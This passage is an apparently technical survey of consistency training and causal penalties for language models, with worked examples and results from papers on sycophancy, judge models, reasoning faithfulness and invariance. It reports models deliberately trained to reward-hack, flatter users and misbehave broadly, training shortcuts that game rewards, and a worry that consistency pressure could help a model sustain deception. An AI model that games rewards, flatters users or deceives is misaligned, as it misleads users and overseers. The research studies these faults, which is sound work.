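A hard constraint generally has no gradient, so developers apply it when the model is in use, by discarding conflicting answers. The weighted penalty works as a reward in reinforcement learning. In the projection, p is the model's distribution over groups of answers, q is any distribution that satisfies the constraint, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Training moves the model towards the nearest consistent distribution.

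Suppose a question has a right answer A and a wrong answer B. The model answers A 80% of the time after a neutral prompt, but only 40% of the time when the user favours B. If one answer is sampled separately after each prompt, both are A with probability 0.32 and both are B with probability 0.12. The nearest consistent distribution keeps the ratio of these two probabilities, which gives A a probability of 0.32/0.44, or 73%. To approximate it, a developer can sample pairs of answers, keep those that agree and fine-tune on them. If the model learns the kept answers exactly, it answers A 73% of the time after either prompt. Separately sampled answers still conflict in 40% of pairs, but a second round of sampling and fine-tuning raises the probability of A to 88%, and a third raises it to 98%.

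The outcome depends on the starting probabilities. If the user's opinion lowers the probability of A to 10% instead of 40%, both samples are A with probability 0.08 and B with probability 0.18. The probability of A is then 31% after the first round, 16% after the second and 4% after the third. The model becomes consistent by giving the wrong answer to the neutral prompt as well.

Pres and colleagues argue for the approach mainly on practical grounds. They say that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing the right answer, and that a language model can do much of the judging. They also expect training on some relations to carry over to others, as instruction training carries over to new instructions. These are arguments from a position paper, not experimental results.

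Training for consistency can lead to trivial solutions, such as overcautious answers, which they suggest ruling out by limiting how far the model moves from its starting point, as an alternative to keeping the main objective. Constraints may also hurt tasks in which the answer should depend on context, and the question of when consistency becomes harmful rigidity is left open. They also worry that strong pressure towards consistency could favour a model with a stable representation of itself, which might help it keep up a deceptive policy. They do not consider this decisive, because a model that described its own behaviour accurately would be easier to audit.

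### Fine-tuning on outputs that agree

An early method compares a model's responses to a "generator" prompt, which asks for an answer, and a "validator" prompt, which asks whether the answer is right. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ChatGPT, which answered 15 to "what is 7+8" but marked "7+8=15" as false.

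A validator that approved everything would always agree with the generator. To prevent this, the researchers sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, which the validator should reject, or presented two options in random order. They then kept the pairs in which generator and validator agreed, fine-tuned the model on both responses, and repeated the process with the new model.

The table shows averages over six tasks for Alpaca-30B, an open model of the time. The tasks include arithmetic, trivia and rewriting text in a given style. GPT-4 graded the generated answers on three of the six.

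| Training | Consistency | Generator score | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 64% | 80% |
| Own outputs, unfiltered | 63% | 64% | 81% |
| Consistent outputs, one round | 86% | 76% | 87% |
| Two rounds | 93% | 77% | 88% |
| Three rounds | 94% | 74% | 88% |

The filter matters, since training on unfiltered outputs changed little. Most of the gain in quality came in the first round, but consistency kept rising afterward. On an arithmetic planning task, consistency rose from 82% to 97% between the first and third rounds, while the generator's accuracy fell from 63% to 48%. On trivia, three rounds raised consistency from 80% to 96% but raised the generator's accuracy only from 66.3% to 67.5%, slightly less than unfiltered training achieved.

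Li and colleagues explain the gains by saying that agreement filters for quality. On trivia, accuracy was about 10 points higher for answers the validator agreed with than for the others. The generator and the validator can learn from each other if they have different strengths, but if one is much stronger, only the weaker one improves. With a seven-billion-parameter model, consistency rose on both tasks tested, but answer quality sometimes fell below the baselines, perhaps because too many of the agreeing pairs were wrong.

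Deductive closure training, which Akyürek and colleagues published in 2024, applies a similar filter to sets of facts. The model generates statements that follow from a given statement or contradict it, and the method selects a consistent set for fine-tuning. Pres and colleagues compare this to one round of the projection. When no outside facts are supplied, the selection relies on the model's own probabilities. If the model assigns high probability to several false statements that support each other, the most probable consistent set may leave out a true statement that conflicts with them.

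### Copying the answer to a neutral prompt

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), proposed by Chua and colleagues in 2024, specifies which of two conflicting answers should change. Each training example has a clean prompt and a wrapped one, which adds a cue that might bias the model. The answer to the clean prompt becomes the target for the wrapped prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, use this form of the loss:

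L_BCT = − Σₜ Σᵥ p_clean(v) log p_wrapped(v)

The sums run over positions t and vocabulary tokens v, and the clean probabilities are constants. The gradient with respect to the wrapped logit of token v is therefore p_wrapped(v) − p_clean(v), with no sampling noise.

In one of the paper's pairs, the clean prompt is a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7, and in the wrapped prompt the user suggests 14. Suppose the model gives "7" a probability of 0.9 after the clean prompt and 0.3 after the wrapped one. The gradient is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, so training raises the probability of 7. If the clean probability were only 0.1, the gradient would be 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, and training would make the right answer less likely. BCT therefore moves the model's answer to the wrapped prompt toward its answer to the clean prompt, whether or not that answer is correct.

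Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares the network's internal activations instead of its output. The program records the activations in each layer for the clean prompt and holds them constant. It penalizes the average squared difference between these and the activations for the wrapped prompt. This penalty is differentiable, so backpropagation doesn't need a substitute for it, and nobody has to specify an answer.

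Irpan and colleagues reported that such training made models less sycophantic and more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). They used ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were already mostly good.

Both methods also assume the added cue is irrelevant. In another of Africa and Mani's prompt pairs, a user asks what to do with an emergency fund, and the wrapped version adds that the user will accept significant risks for higher returns. Ignoring that sentence may prevent reckless advice, but a good financial adviser would take it into account.

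### A reward for consistent judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge whether another model's response breaks a set of rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges are more lenient when they see all the rules at once. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged an AI response that told a parent melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. It found that the response broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57 rules. Across six judges, the verdict on all the rules together conflicted with the verdicts on each rule separately in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with 57.

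GRPO training rewarded Gemma-4-31B for making its verdict on a whole set of rules match its separate verdicts on each rule. The original model first judged each rule on its own, twice. Breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set, and the reward for a verdict on the set is the estimated probability that the combined separate verdicts agree with it. If the original model finds one rule broken in one of its two attempts and no other violations, "broken" and "not broken" both earn 0.5.

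On new cases, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model could have gamed the reward by changing its verdicts on individual rules or by giving the same verdict every time. The researchers used a KL penalty against changes to the individual verdicts, and only 3.7% of these changed, compared with 36.4% of verdicts on the whole set. The trained model still used all three verdicts ("yes", "no" and "unsure"). Its average reasoning length also rose from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens, and it seemed to examine each rule more closely.

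The new verdicts may not be better, because combining many separate verdicts also combines their errors. If a judge wrongly flagged each of 57 rules 2% of the time, independently, it would find a violation in 68% of faultless responses. Liao and colleagues found nearly the same rate of inconsistency when they took the median of five attempts, which shows that random variation is not the main cause. But if a judge misreads a rule every time it sees that rule alone, the reward trains it to repeat the error in its full verdict. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that using the full verdict as the training target instead would be equally valid.

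Revising the rules also made the model more consistent, without any training. Two revised sets that explicitly state which rules take priority turned 17.8% and 21.4% of all test cases from inconsistent to consistent, and only 4.0% from consistent to inconsistent.

### Consistency training on misaligned models

If consistency training spreads what a model already does, its effect on a badly behaved model could be harmful. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They started from seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and taught them four kinds of fault:

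- Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that only passes the known tests.
- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation is reliance on an irrelevant cue. The models learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned the ambiance.
- The sycophantic models learned from about 20 problems on greatest common divisors, in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The test was whether they also confirmed wrong answers.

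For five of the methods, the researchers fine-tuned each faulty model on its own new answers to several hundred held-out prompts. BCT and ACT used pairs of prompts. The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The share of runs in which the rate fell is in brackets. The last row is a control in which the model trains on its most likely answer, without any comparison or scoring.

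| Method and training target | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence: likeliest of three samples | −2.8 (44%) | 0.0 (45%) | +2.2 (28%) | +4.2 (12%) |
| Diverse decoding: best of three answers according to a ranking model | −27.7 (80%) | +0.2 (38%) | −3.9 (61%) | −1.7 (42%) |
| Multi-view: answers that match in two formats | −2.0 (44%) | −1.4 (74%) | +2.5 (36%) | +4.2 (20%) |
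| Self-refinement: the model's revision of its draft | −11.6 (80%) | −5.3 (76%) | +0.1 (48%) | +7.8 (24%) |
| Self-rewarding: answer with the model's own grade attached | −1.5 (40%) | −1.9 (68%) | −2.7 (60%) | +6.0 (24%) |
| BCT | −48.5 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) | −13.2 (70%) | +10.0 (35%) |
| ACT | −55.2 (100%) | −17.2 (95%) | +9.5 (30%) | +18.8 (10%) |
| Control: most likely answer | −7.1 (70%) | −0.8 (80%) | +1.2 (40%) | −0.7 (30%) |

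Across all methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. Results varied widely between runs. Six results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons: BCT and ACT each reduced both reward hacking and emergent misalignment, while ACT and the self-confidence method each increased sycophancy.

The large reductions with BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models. In one table, models trained with these methods average 26% and 28% on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing scores 25%, while models trained with the other methods score about 52%. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to exploit a test. The figures are uncertain, though, because another table implies an average of about 33% for the runs that score 52% in the first.

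The increase in sycophancy with BCT and ACT seems to contradict the findings of Irpan and colleagues. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. This explanation is hard to apply to the published example, where the clean prompt asks for a divisor and offers no opinion to agree with.

#### Selection by score

Self-confidence and diverse decoding choose among several answers by a score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. Africa and Mani prove that if η rises with s, choosing the highest-scoring of k answers increases misalignment, and more so for larger k. If η falls with s, the choice reduces misalignment.

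Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic, and we pick the highest-scoring of three. If sycophantic answers always score higher than the others, we pick one whenever at least one of the three is sycophantic, so the rate rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If they always score lower, we pick one only when all three are sycophantic, so the rate falls to 0.4³, or 6%. If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the rate stays at 40%.

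In most of the experiments, η varied by less than 10 points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring answers, which is too little to explain the larger changes. In a test on reward hacking with an 8-billion-parameter model, using a single answer without selection worked about as well as choosing among up to 16.

Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is training on a set of answers that differs from the model's normal output. Some difference is necessary because the first step of fine-tuning a model on its own ordinary samples has no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline from a reward doesn't change the average gradient. These answers differed from ordinary samples in several ways. Many came from low-randomness sampling, all had a length limit of 256 tokens, and some were revisions or carried grades.

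The control's results support this account for reward hacking and emergent misalignment, which the control reduced about as often as most of the other methods did. The control barely changed average sycophancy, so the paper attributes the increase in sycophancy to selection and refinement. The evidence for this is weaker, because only the multi-view method increased sycophancy significantly more than the control in direct comparisons, and the flat η curves for sycophancy suggest that selection by score should have had little effect.

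#### Scale and artificial faults

With 70-billion-parameter models, the effect on reward hacking reversed. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack rewards more coherently, which makes the behaviour more stable. They ran each combination of model and method only once at this size.

They explain the difference between the faults in a similar way, proposing that training removes brittle behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. As evidence, they compare how an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model answered the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, this comparison measures variation between two models, while the explanation concerns variation within one.

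An artificial fault, such as a habit learned from 20 arithmetic problems, may also respond to training differently from a natural one, such as sycophancy that develops over months of preference training. The starting model mattered too. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but had almost no effect (−0.2) in the instruction-tuned version. The experiments did not cover models that deceive in pursuit of a goal. They do show that consistency training can reduce one fault while increasing another, so developers should repeat safety tests afterward.

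### When agreement tracks truth

A common reward for an answer's agreement with other samples is the logarithm of the fraction of samples that give that answer, which can be computed without an answer key. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2026) describes this reward and extends it to several languages.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving the same wrong answer six times and the right one four times. Each wrong answer gets a reward of log 0.6 = −0.51, and each right answer gets log 0.4 = −0.92. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely, which widens the gap between the rewards. If we follow the exact gradient on the logits of the two answers in steps of size 1, the probability of the wrong answer rises from 60% to 89% after five steps and 97% after ten.

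Training has raised the chance that two samples agree from 52% to 95%, which is what the training signal rewards. But the model now almost never gives the right answer, and its samples rarely disagree, so users lose a possible warning of the error. Nakkiran and colleagues measure confidence by the share of matching samples. By that measure, the model's confidence in the wrong answer would rise from 60% to 97%.

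Agreement is a better sign of correctness when a model's wrong answers differ from each other. If a model solves a problem only 30% of the time but spreads its errors evenly over seven other numbers, the right answer is still the most common and earns the highest reward. Errors in mathematics are often spread out this way. Yes-or-no questions have only one possible wrong answer, and in sycophancy the user's suggestion leads the model to repeat the same wrong answer.

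Comparing languages can help in the same way if the model makes different mistakes in each. Elhady and colleagues had models translate 1,000 English mathematics questions into other languages, and rewarded each answer by its share of the answers across all the languages. Average accuracy on a multilingual test rose from 44.2% to 59.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.2% to 76.9% for a 14-billion-parameter one. But in Swahili, one of the weakest languages, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 19.8% to 17.6%.

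Training a model to agree with itself can raise its average accuracy while making it wrong every time on some questions. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to each of 100 questions 60% of the time and a single alternative 40% of the time. The most common answer is right on 70 questions and the alternative is right on the other 30, so average accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. Training to full agreement raises accuracy to 70%, the same as a majority vote would achieve without training. The gap between the model's confidence and the accuracy of its most common answer grows from 10 points to 30, because the model is now certain of all 100 answers. If the most common answer had been right on only 30 questions and the alternative on the other 70, the same training would have lowered accuracy from 46% to 30%, with the same gain in consistency.

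## Causal penalties on reasoning, inputs and internal states

Consistency training rewards a model for giving compatible answers to related prompts. Causal penalties also cover cases where the answer should change. Researchers use the word "causal" for three different properties:

- The answer depends on the written reasoning, so corrupting a decisive step changes the answer.
- The answer ignores irrelevant features of the input, such as the hospital's name in a medical record.
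- The network's internal variables match a causal model that someone has written down, such as a program that adds two numbers and then adds a third.

A model can have all three properties and still be wrong about causes in the world. Suppose a model recommends a drug that doesn't work, after writing in its reasoning that the drug lowers blood pressure. Changing that sentence changes the recommendation, the hospital's name has no effect on it, and a group of neurons represents "lowers blood pressure" exactly as in the developer's diagram.

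### What text leaves undetermined

As in the earlier barometer example, different causal structures can produce the same data. Suppose the barometer reads low on half of all days, and storms occur on 80% of the low days and 20% of the others. At least three structures fit these figures:

| Structure | Storms on days with a low reading | Storms if someone pushes the needle down |
|---|---|---|
| The needle causes storms | 80% | 80% |
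| Storms move the needle | 80% | 50% |
| Low air pressure causes both | 80% | 50% |

Cross-entropy on a log of these days therefore favours none of the three. With three or more variables, patterns of statistical independence can rule out some structures, but only under further assumptions, for instance that no unrecorded factor influences two of the variables.

Real text also contains reports of experiments and statements about causes. A model can learn from these that pushing the needle doesn't bring rain. The causal information then comes from whoever did the experiment or wrote the explanation, and the model may repeat it whether or not it is right.

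Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Better Think Thrice* that training data mostly contain ordinary questions, such as whether 6 is divisible by 2. A model can answer these correctly without learning what would follow if 6 were a prime number. Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) write in *Invariant Language Modeling* that it is unclear which variables a causal model of language should contain. A developer who wants a causal penalty therefore has to supply interventions or assumptions.

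### Corrupting a step of the reasoning

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, supply edits to the model's own reasoning. They call the method Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR), and the paper's listing now has the title *Causal Consistency Regularization*. A training step has five parts:

1. The model reads a question X, writes its reasoning T and gives an answer. The program computes the cross-entropy on the right answer.
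2. A much smaller network, the editor, makes one to three changes to the reasoning, such as replacing a minus sign with a plus sign. The result is T′.
3. A verifier, such as a rule-based checker, reads both versions. The penalty applies only if the original passes and the edited version fails.
4. The model reads the question again with the edited reasoning, which gives a second set of answer probabilities.
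5. The program rewards a large difference between the two sets, measured by the KL divergence.

The loss is

L = −log p(right answer | T, X) − λ KL( p(Y | T, X) ‖ p(Y | T′, X) )

with λ = 0.5. The editor's changes are discrete, so the editor learns by the score-function estimator. Its reward favours short edits that break valid reasoning and move the answer.

Both passes treat the reasoning as fixed text. The answer probabilities are differentiable given that text, but no gradient flows through the sampling of T or the edit. The term therefore trains the step from reasoning to answer and gives no direct signal for writing better reasoning.

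In the paper's example, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. The reasoning ends with 20 − 8 = 12, and the edit turns the minus into a plus. Suppose 12 and 28 are the only possible answers, and the model gives 12 a probability of 0.9 after the original reasoning. For different probabilities of 12 after the edited reasoning, the table shows the KL divergence and the gradient of the loss with respect to the corresponding logit.

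| Probability of 12 after the edit | KL divergence | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 5.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.000001 | 12.11 | 0.45 |

The first row shows a model that ignores its reasoning completely, which is the case the penalty is meant to correct. The KL divergence is at its minimum there, so the gradient is zero. Training can start only because real networks always respond at least slightly to a change in the text.

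The last rows show the opposite problem. KL has no upper bound, so the total loss can fall without limit as the probability of 12 approaches zero. The gradient levels off at 0.45, whereas the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the original answer improves. Bounded measures avoid this with only slightly lower sensitivity. Akter and colleagues report 83.7% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 82.4% with total variation distance, compared with 85.1% for KL.

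The paper is unclear about whether gradients flow through the second pass. Its algorithm differentiates the whole loss, but according to an appendix, training does not need to store the second pass's intermediate activations. If the program doesn't recompute them either, backpropagation can only change the answer the model gives after the original reasoning. The KL term would then mainly make the model more confident in that answer.

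### What the sensitivity score measures

Sensitivity here is the share of correctly answered questions on which corrupting the reasoning changes the answer. The results are for Llama-2-13B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Process supervision and process reward models both use feedback on individual steps.

| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 22.4% |
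| Process supervision | 82.1% | 45.7% |
| Process reward model | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| CSR | 80.5% | 85.1% |

With random edits instead of the trained editor, sensitivity was 61.2%. The paper's figures are not fully consistent. The GSM8K results broken down by type of edit average 80.0% rather than 85.1%, and two tables list 84.6% and 80.5% for the same method on HotpotQA.

The increase is also less surprising than it looks, because CSR rewards a model for changing its answer probabilities after an edit, and the score counts changed answers. Better evidence comes from edits that the training did not include. After training on arithmetic signs, the model changed its answer in 71.4% of cases when the edit altered a comparison, compared with 12.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, sensitivity rose from 28.1% to 49.3%.

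On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, CSR raised sensitivity from 28.7% to 67.3%. The share of answers that stayed the same after harmless rewording also rose, from 65.8% to 86.2%, which suggests that the model did not raise its score just by changing its answer after every edit.

However, the score does not depend on whether the new answer is correct. A model that output "7" whenever it detected an arithmetic error would get a perfect score. The KL term has the same problem, since it rewards any movement away from the original answer.

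Jessie's problem shows why an unchanged answer isn't always a fault. The editor changed the sign but not the result, so the edited line reads 20 + 8 = 12. The ordinary model answered 12 and the CSR model answered 28. A model might answer 12 because it ignored the reasoning, corrected the wrong sign, or copied the number at the end of the line. A user would want the correction, since Jessie has 12 dollars left. If the model copied the number, its answer did depend on the reasoning, so the 22.4% for ordinary fine-tuning may understate how much that model used what it wrote. Changing the written result to 28 as well would help distinguish copying from the other two explanations.

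Following corrupted steps can lower accuracy when the errors are the model's own. If a model makes such an error in 10% of its solutions and recovers from half of them, training it never to recover would lower its accuracy by five percentage points. The measured drop on GSM8K was only 0.8 points, so either this effect was small there or something else offset it.

Reasoning that reaches a result in two ways raises a similar difficulty. Corrupting one route makes the verifier reject the text, but the other route still supports the answer, so the model may well be right to keep it. Akter and colleagues list such cases, 4.7% of the GSM8K test, among the method's failures because sensitivity was only 52.1%.

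CSR also depends on the verifier, which is easy to build for arithmetic but hard for open-ended text. On GSM8K, sensitivity fell to 71.8% with a crude verifier that was right 61.3% of the time. In a pilot study on open questions with retrieved documents, CSR raised sensitivity only from 18.3% to 34.9%.

### Undoing a change to the question

Lin and colleagues' double counterfactual consistency (DCC) method needs no verifier. The model answers a question, changes one of the question's premises and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The score is 1 if the first and third answers match and 0 otherwise. In the question about Jessie, the model might answer 12, raise the price to 3 dollars and answer 8, then restore the price and answer 12 again.

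Lin and colleagues argue that passing requires both a correct intervention and a correct prediction of its effect. But the score does not depend on the middle answer, so a model that answered 12, 15 and 12 would pass. A model that gave a wrong first answer and repeated it would also pass.

The match between two sampled answers has no gradient, so Lin and colleagues either resample until the answers agree or use the match score as a reward in GRPO. During training, the model can take a shortcut by copying the first answer into the third, because all three are in the same text. Lin and colleagues had to stop training early to prevent this. Generating the three answers separately would remove the shortcut but would take more computation.

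Both uses of the score improved accuracy for most models on versions of GSM8K with an added condition or an irrelevant detail. On altered programming questions, Llama models improved and the others got worse. On the original GSM8K, there was little or no gain over showing the model examples. The GRPO version trained on the test questions without their answers, so its results do not show whether the benefit carries over to new questions.

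### Influence scores as a reward

Instead of editing text, one can compute how sensitive one part of it is to small changes in another. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (CE-PO; Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the links from the prompt to the reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and from the prompt directly to the answer.

For the link from reasoning to answer, the program differentiates the log-probability of the answer with respect to the vector of numbers that represents each reasoning token. The derivatives form a matrix J with one row per token. The program then shuffles the tokens, recomputes the derivatives and removes the main directions of the shuffled matrix from J, because those directions reflect length and word frequency rather than meaning. The score is

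S = σ₁² / ‖J‖²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the remaining matrix, which measures its strength along its main direction, and ‖J‖² is the sum of its squared entries. A weighted power mean combines the three scores with a measure of answer quality. The result is a reward for PPO or GRPO, and no gradient passes through it.

Wang and colleagues say that the derivatives only approximate causal effects. They describe the effect of an infinitesimal change, whereas replacing a word is a large change. Another limitation is that the score S does not depend on the size of J. If every derivative were a thousand times smaller, the answer would barely depend on the reasoning, but S would be the same. If the answer depended on just one token, J would have a single nonzero row and S would be 1, the highest possible score. The reward therefore favours concentrated influence, even if that influence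 is weak or inappropriate.

Without the shuffling step, the model learned to write increasingly long responses, up to the limit of 2,048 tokens. CE-PO with the shuffling step improved average accuracy on four reasoning tests for all five models. When it was used with GRPO, the gain over the same training without the influence scores was about 2 to 6.5 points. The maximum gain the paper highlights, 9.58 points, compares one trained model with its untrained version.

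The ablations on Llama-3-8B are hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. The untrained model averaged 43.6%. Removing any one of the three links lowered the trained model's average to between 28% and 32%, but removing the answer-quality reward gave an average of 46.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a broken causal chain, and they also found that responses grew longer again. A reward that becomes harmful when one component is removed is a fragile basis for training, whatever its components measure.

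These experiments measured answer quality by how similar the model's text was to a reference answer. The main comparison does not include a run with only the usual right-or-wrong reward, so it does not show whether CE-PO improves on standard practice.

### Reasoning that predicts behaviour

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train a model's reasoning to be informative about its behaviour. They add a cue to a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The reasoning should mention the cue if it changes the model's answer, and should not claim that the cue had an effect if it didn't.

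Another language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It then predicts what the first model answers without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its own reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. The training loss is

L = −R log p(good text) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(bad text))

where the good text led to a correct prediction, the bad text did not, and the weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator. This is the filtering and fine-tuning described earlier, with the simulator as the filter and an unlikelihood term added.

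As written, the second term has almost no effect because the probability of a whole text is too small to produce a useful gradient. It matters only if the program applies it token by token, as the original unlikelihood loss does.

Hase and Potts measure success by the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detects a cue that changed the answer, and how often it correctly finds no influence. A simulator that always reported an influence would score zero. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, training raised this measure by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On cues not included in training, rewriting reached 81%, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning without rewriting.

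The trained model may still follow the cue, even when it discloses doing so. In one example of sycophancy, a user asks whether eating a husband's doughnut was wrong and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without saying that the suggestion had influenced it. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate, but said it would adjust its answer to the user's view and agreed again.

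The benefit was much smaller for other kinds of change. When a language model generated the altered questions, for instance by replacing "most" with "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from more predictable answers rather than from the reasoning. With Qwen3-235B, the measure rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Training on cues did not help with generated questions, nor did training on generated questions help with cues.

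Hase and Potts describe their goal as faithful reasoning, as do Akter and colleagues, but a model could pass either group's test and fail the other. If the model writes "I will defer to the professor" and does so, the simulator predicts its answer well. But deleting that sentence might leave the answer unchanged, which CSR would penalize. Conversely, a model could follow every arithmetic step it writes without mentioning the cue that led it to choose those steps.

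| Method | What changes | What training rewards | How the signal reaches the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | A step of the reasoning | Different answer probabilities | Backpropagation through those probabilities |
| DCC | A premise of the question, then back | Matching first and third answers | GRPO |
| CE-PO | Nothing; derivatives stand in for small changes | Concentrated influence along three links | PPO or GRPO |
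| Counterfactual simulation training | A cue in the prompt, or the whole question | Reasoning from which a reader can predict the other answer | Rewriting, filtering and fine-tuning |

### Invariance across environments

Bias-augmented consistency training teaches a model to ignore a cue that someone has identified. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, aims to make this identification unnecessary. The developer divides the training data into environments, such as different hospitals, and trains a predictor f that relies only on relationships that hold in all of them. The practical version of the loss is

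L = Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ ( d/dw Rₑ(w · f), taken at w = 1 )² ]

where Rₑ is the ordinary loss in environment e, and w is a dummy number that multiplies the predictor's output. If the derivative is not zero, rescaling the output would lower the loss in that environment. The penalty is therefore zero only when no environment would benefit from its own rescaling. Every operation is smooth, so a program can differentiate the penalty like any other loss.

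For example, suppose the target and all features are either +1 or −1, and the loss is squared error. A stable feature matches the target 75% of the time in every environment. An unstable feature matches it 90% of the time in environment A and 80% in environment B.

| Predictor | Loss in A | Loss in B | Derivative in A | Derivative in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × stable feature | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
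| 0.7 × unstable feature | 0.37 | 0.65 | −0.14 | +0.14 |

Ordinary training selects the unstable feature because using it gives a lower loss in both environments. The stable feature has a lower IRM loss only if λ is above about 12, because the squared derivatives are so small.

Now suppose there is a second unstable feature, which matches the target 80% of the time in A and 90% in B, and whose errors are independent of the first feature's. The predictor 0.47 × (first + second) has a loss of 0.34 and zero derivatives in both environments, because the differences between the environments cancel. IRM therefore accepts a predictor that uses only unstable features. In a new environment where each of these features matches the target 10% of the time, this predictor's loss would be about 3.2, while the stable predictor's would still be 0.75.

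Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski gave a general version of this objection in 2020. For a class of linear problems, they proved that IRM can fail unless there are more environments than independent unstable features. For nonlinear problems, they showed that a predictor can nearly satisfy the penalty and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on data that differ enough from the training environments. In language, the possible unstable features far outnumber the environments a developer could provide.

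In the same year, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, published a comparison of IRM and other methods for handling distribution shift. They tested the methods on seven image datasets, using the same tuning procedure for every method. No method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

Peyrard and colleagues adapted the idea to language models without using the penalty. They gave the model one output layer per environment and averaged the layers' predictions. Training alternated between environments, updating the current environment's output layer and the shared body of the network. Earlier work had shown that the equilibrium of this kind of schedule satisfies the IRM condition.

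In one experiment, they continued training two small models on clean Wikipedia articles and on the raw HTML of other articles. On clean test articles, DistilBERT's perplexity was 4.43 with the schedule and 4.71 with ordinary training, and RoBERTa's was 3.66 with the schedule and 3.93 without it. An ensemble with the same output layers but no turn-taking had part of the improvement (4.66 for DistilBERT and 3.79 for RoBERTa), so the schedule itself seems to have helped.

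In another experiment, the two environments differed only in how they used gendered words. The schedule reduced gender bias more than ordinary training did when the altered environment was less than about 80% as large as the original. When the environments were nearly equal in size, the two methods were indistinguishable, which is expected if the mixed data already balance the gendered words.

In both cases the researchers knew in advance what the model should ignore and built the environments accordingly. Peyrard and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of environments defines which correlations count as spurious. For instance, if a developer divided news articles by year, the name of a country's president would vary between environments, and the method would discourage the model from learning it.

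### Causal penalties on reward models

A reward model scores responses during preference training, and the trained model learns its mistakes. If human raters often preferred longer answers, the reward model may reward length itself. *Beyond Reward Hacking: Causal Rewards for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds a penalty to reduce the reward model's dependence on unwanted factors such as length. The method sorts responses into bins by the unwanted factor and penalizes differences between bins in the distribution of the reward model's internal representations. The measure of difference is smooth, so the penalty has an ordinary gradient.

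Equal distributions are the right target only if quality does not vary with length. Suppose 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones are complete. A reward model that detected completeness and ignored length would still have different distributions of representations for long and short answers, and the penalty would push it to discard some information about completeness.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead trains the reward model on pairs of responses. In some pairs, a language model has changed a property that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Other pairs differ mainly in style, and the reward model learns to treat them as ties. This comes closer to making the score change if and only if a property that matters changes. The result depends on whether the language model correctly identifies which properties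 matter and can change one without changing others.

### Swapping internal states

The third meaning of "causal" concerns the network's internal computation. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduces interchange intervention training, which trains a network to compute its answer the same way a given causal model does.

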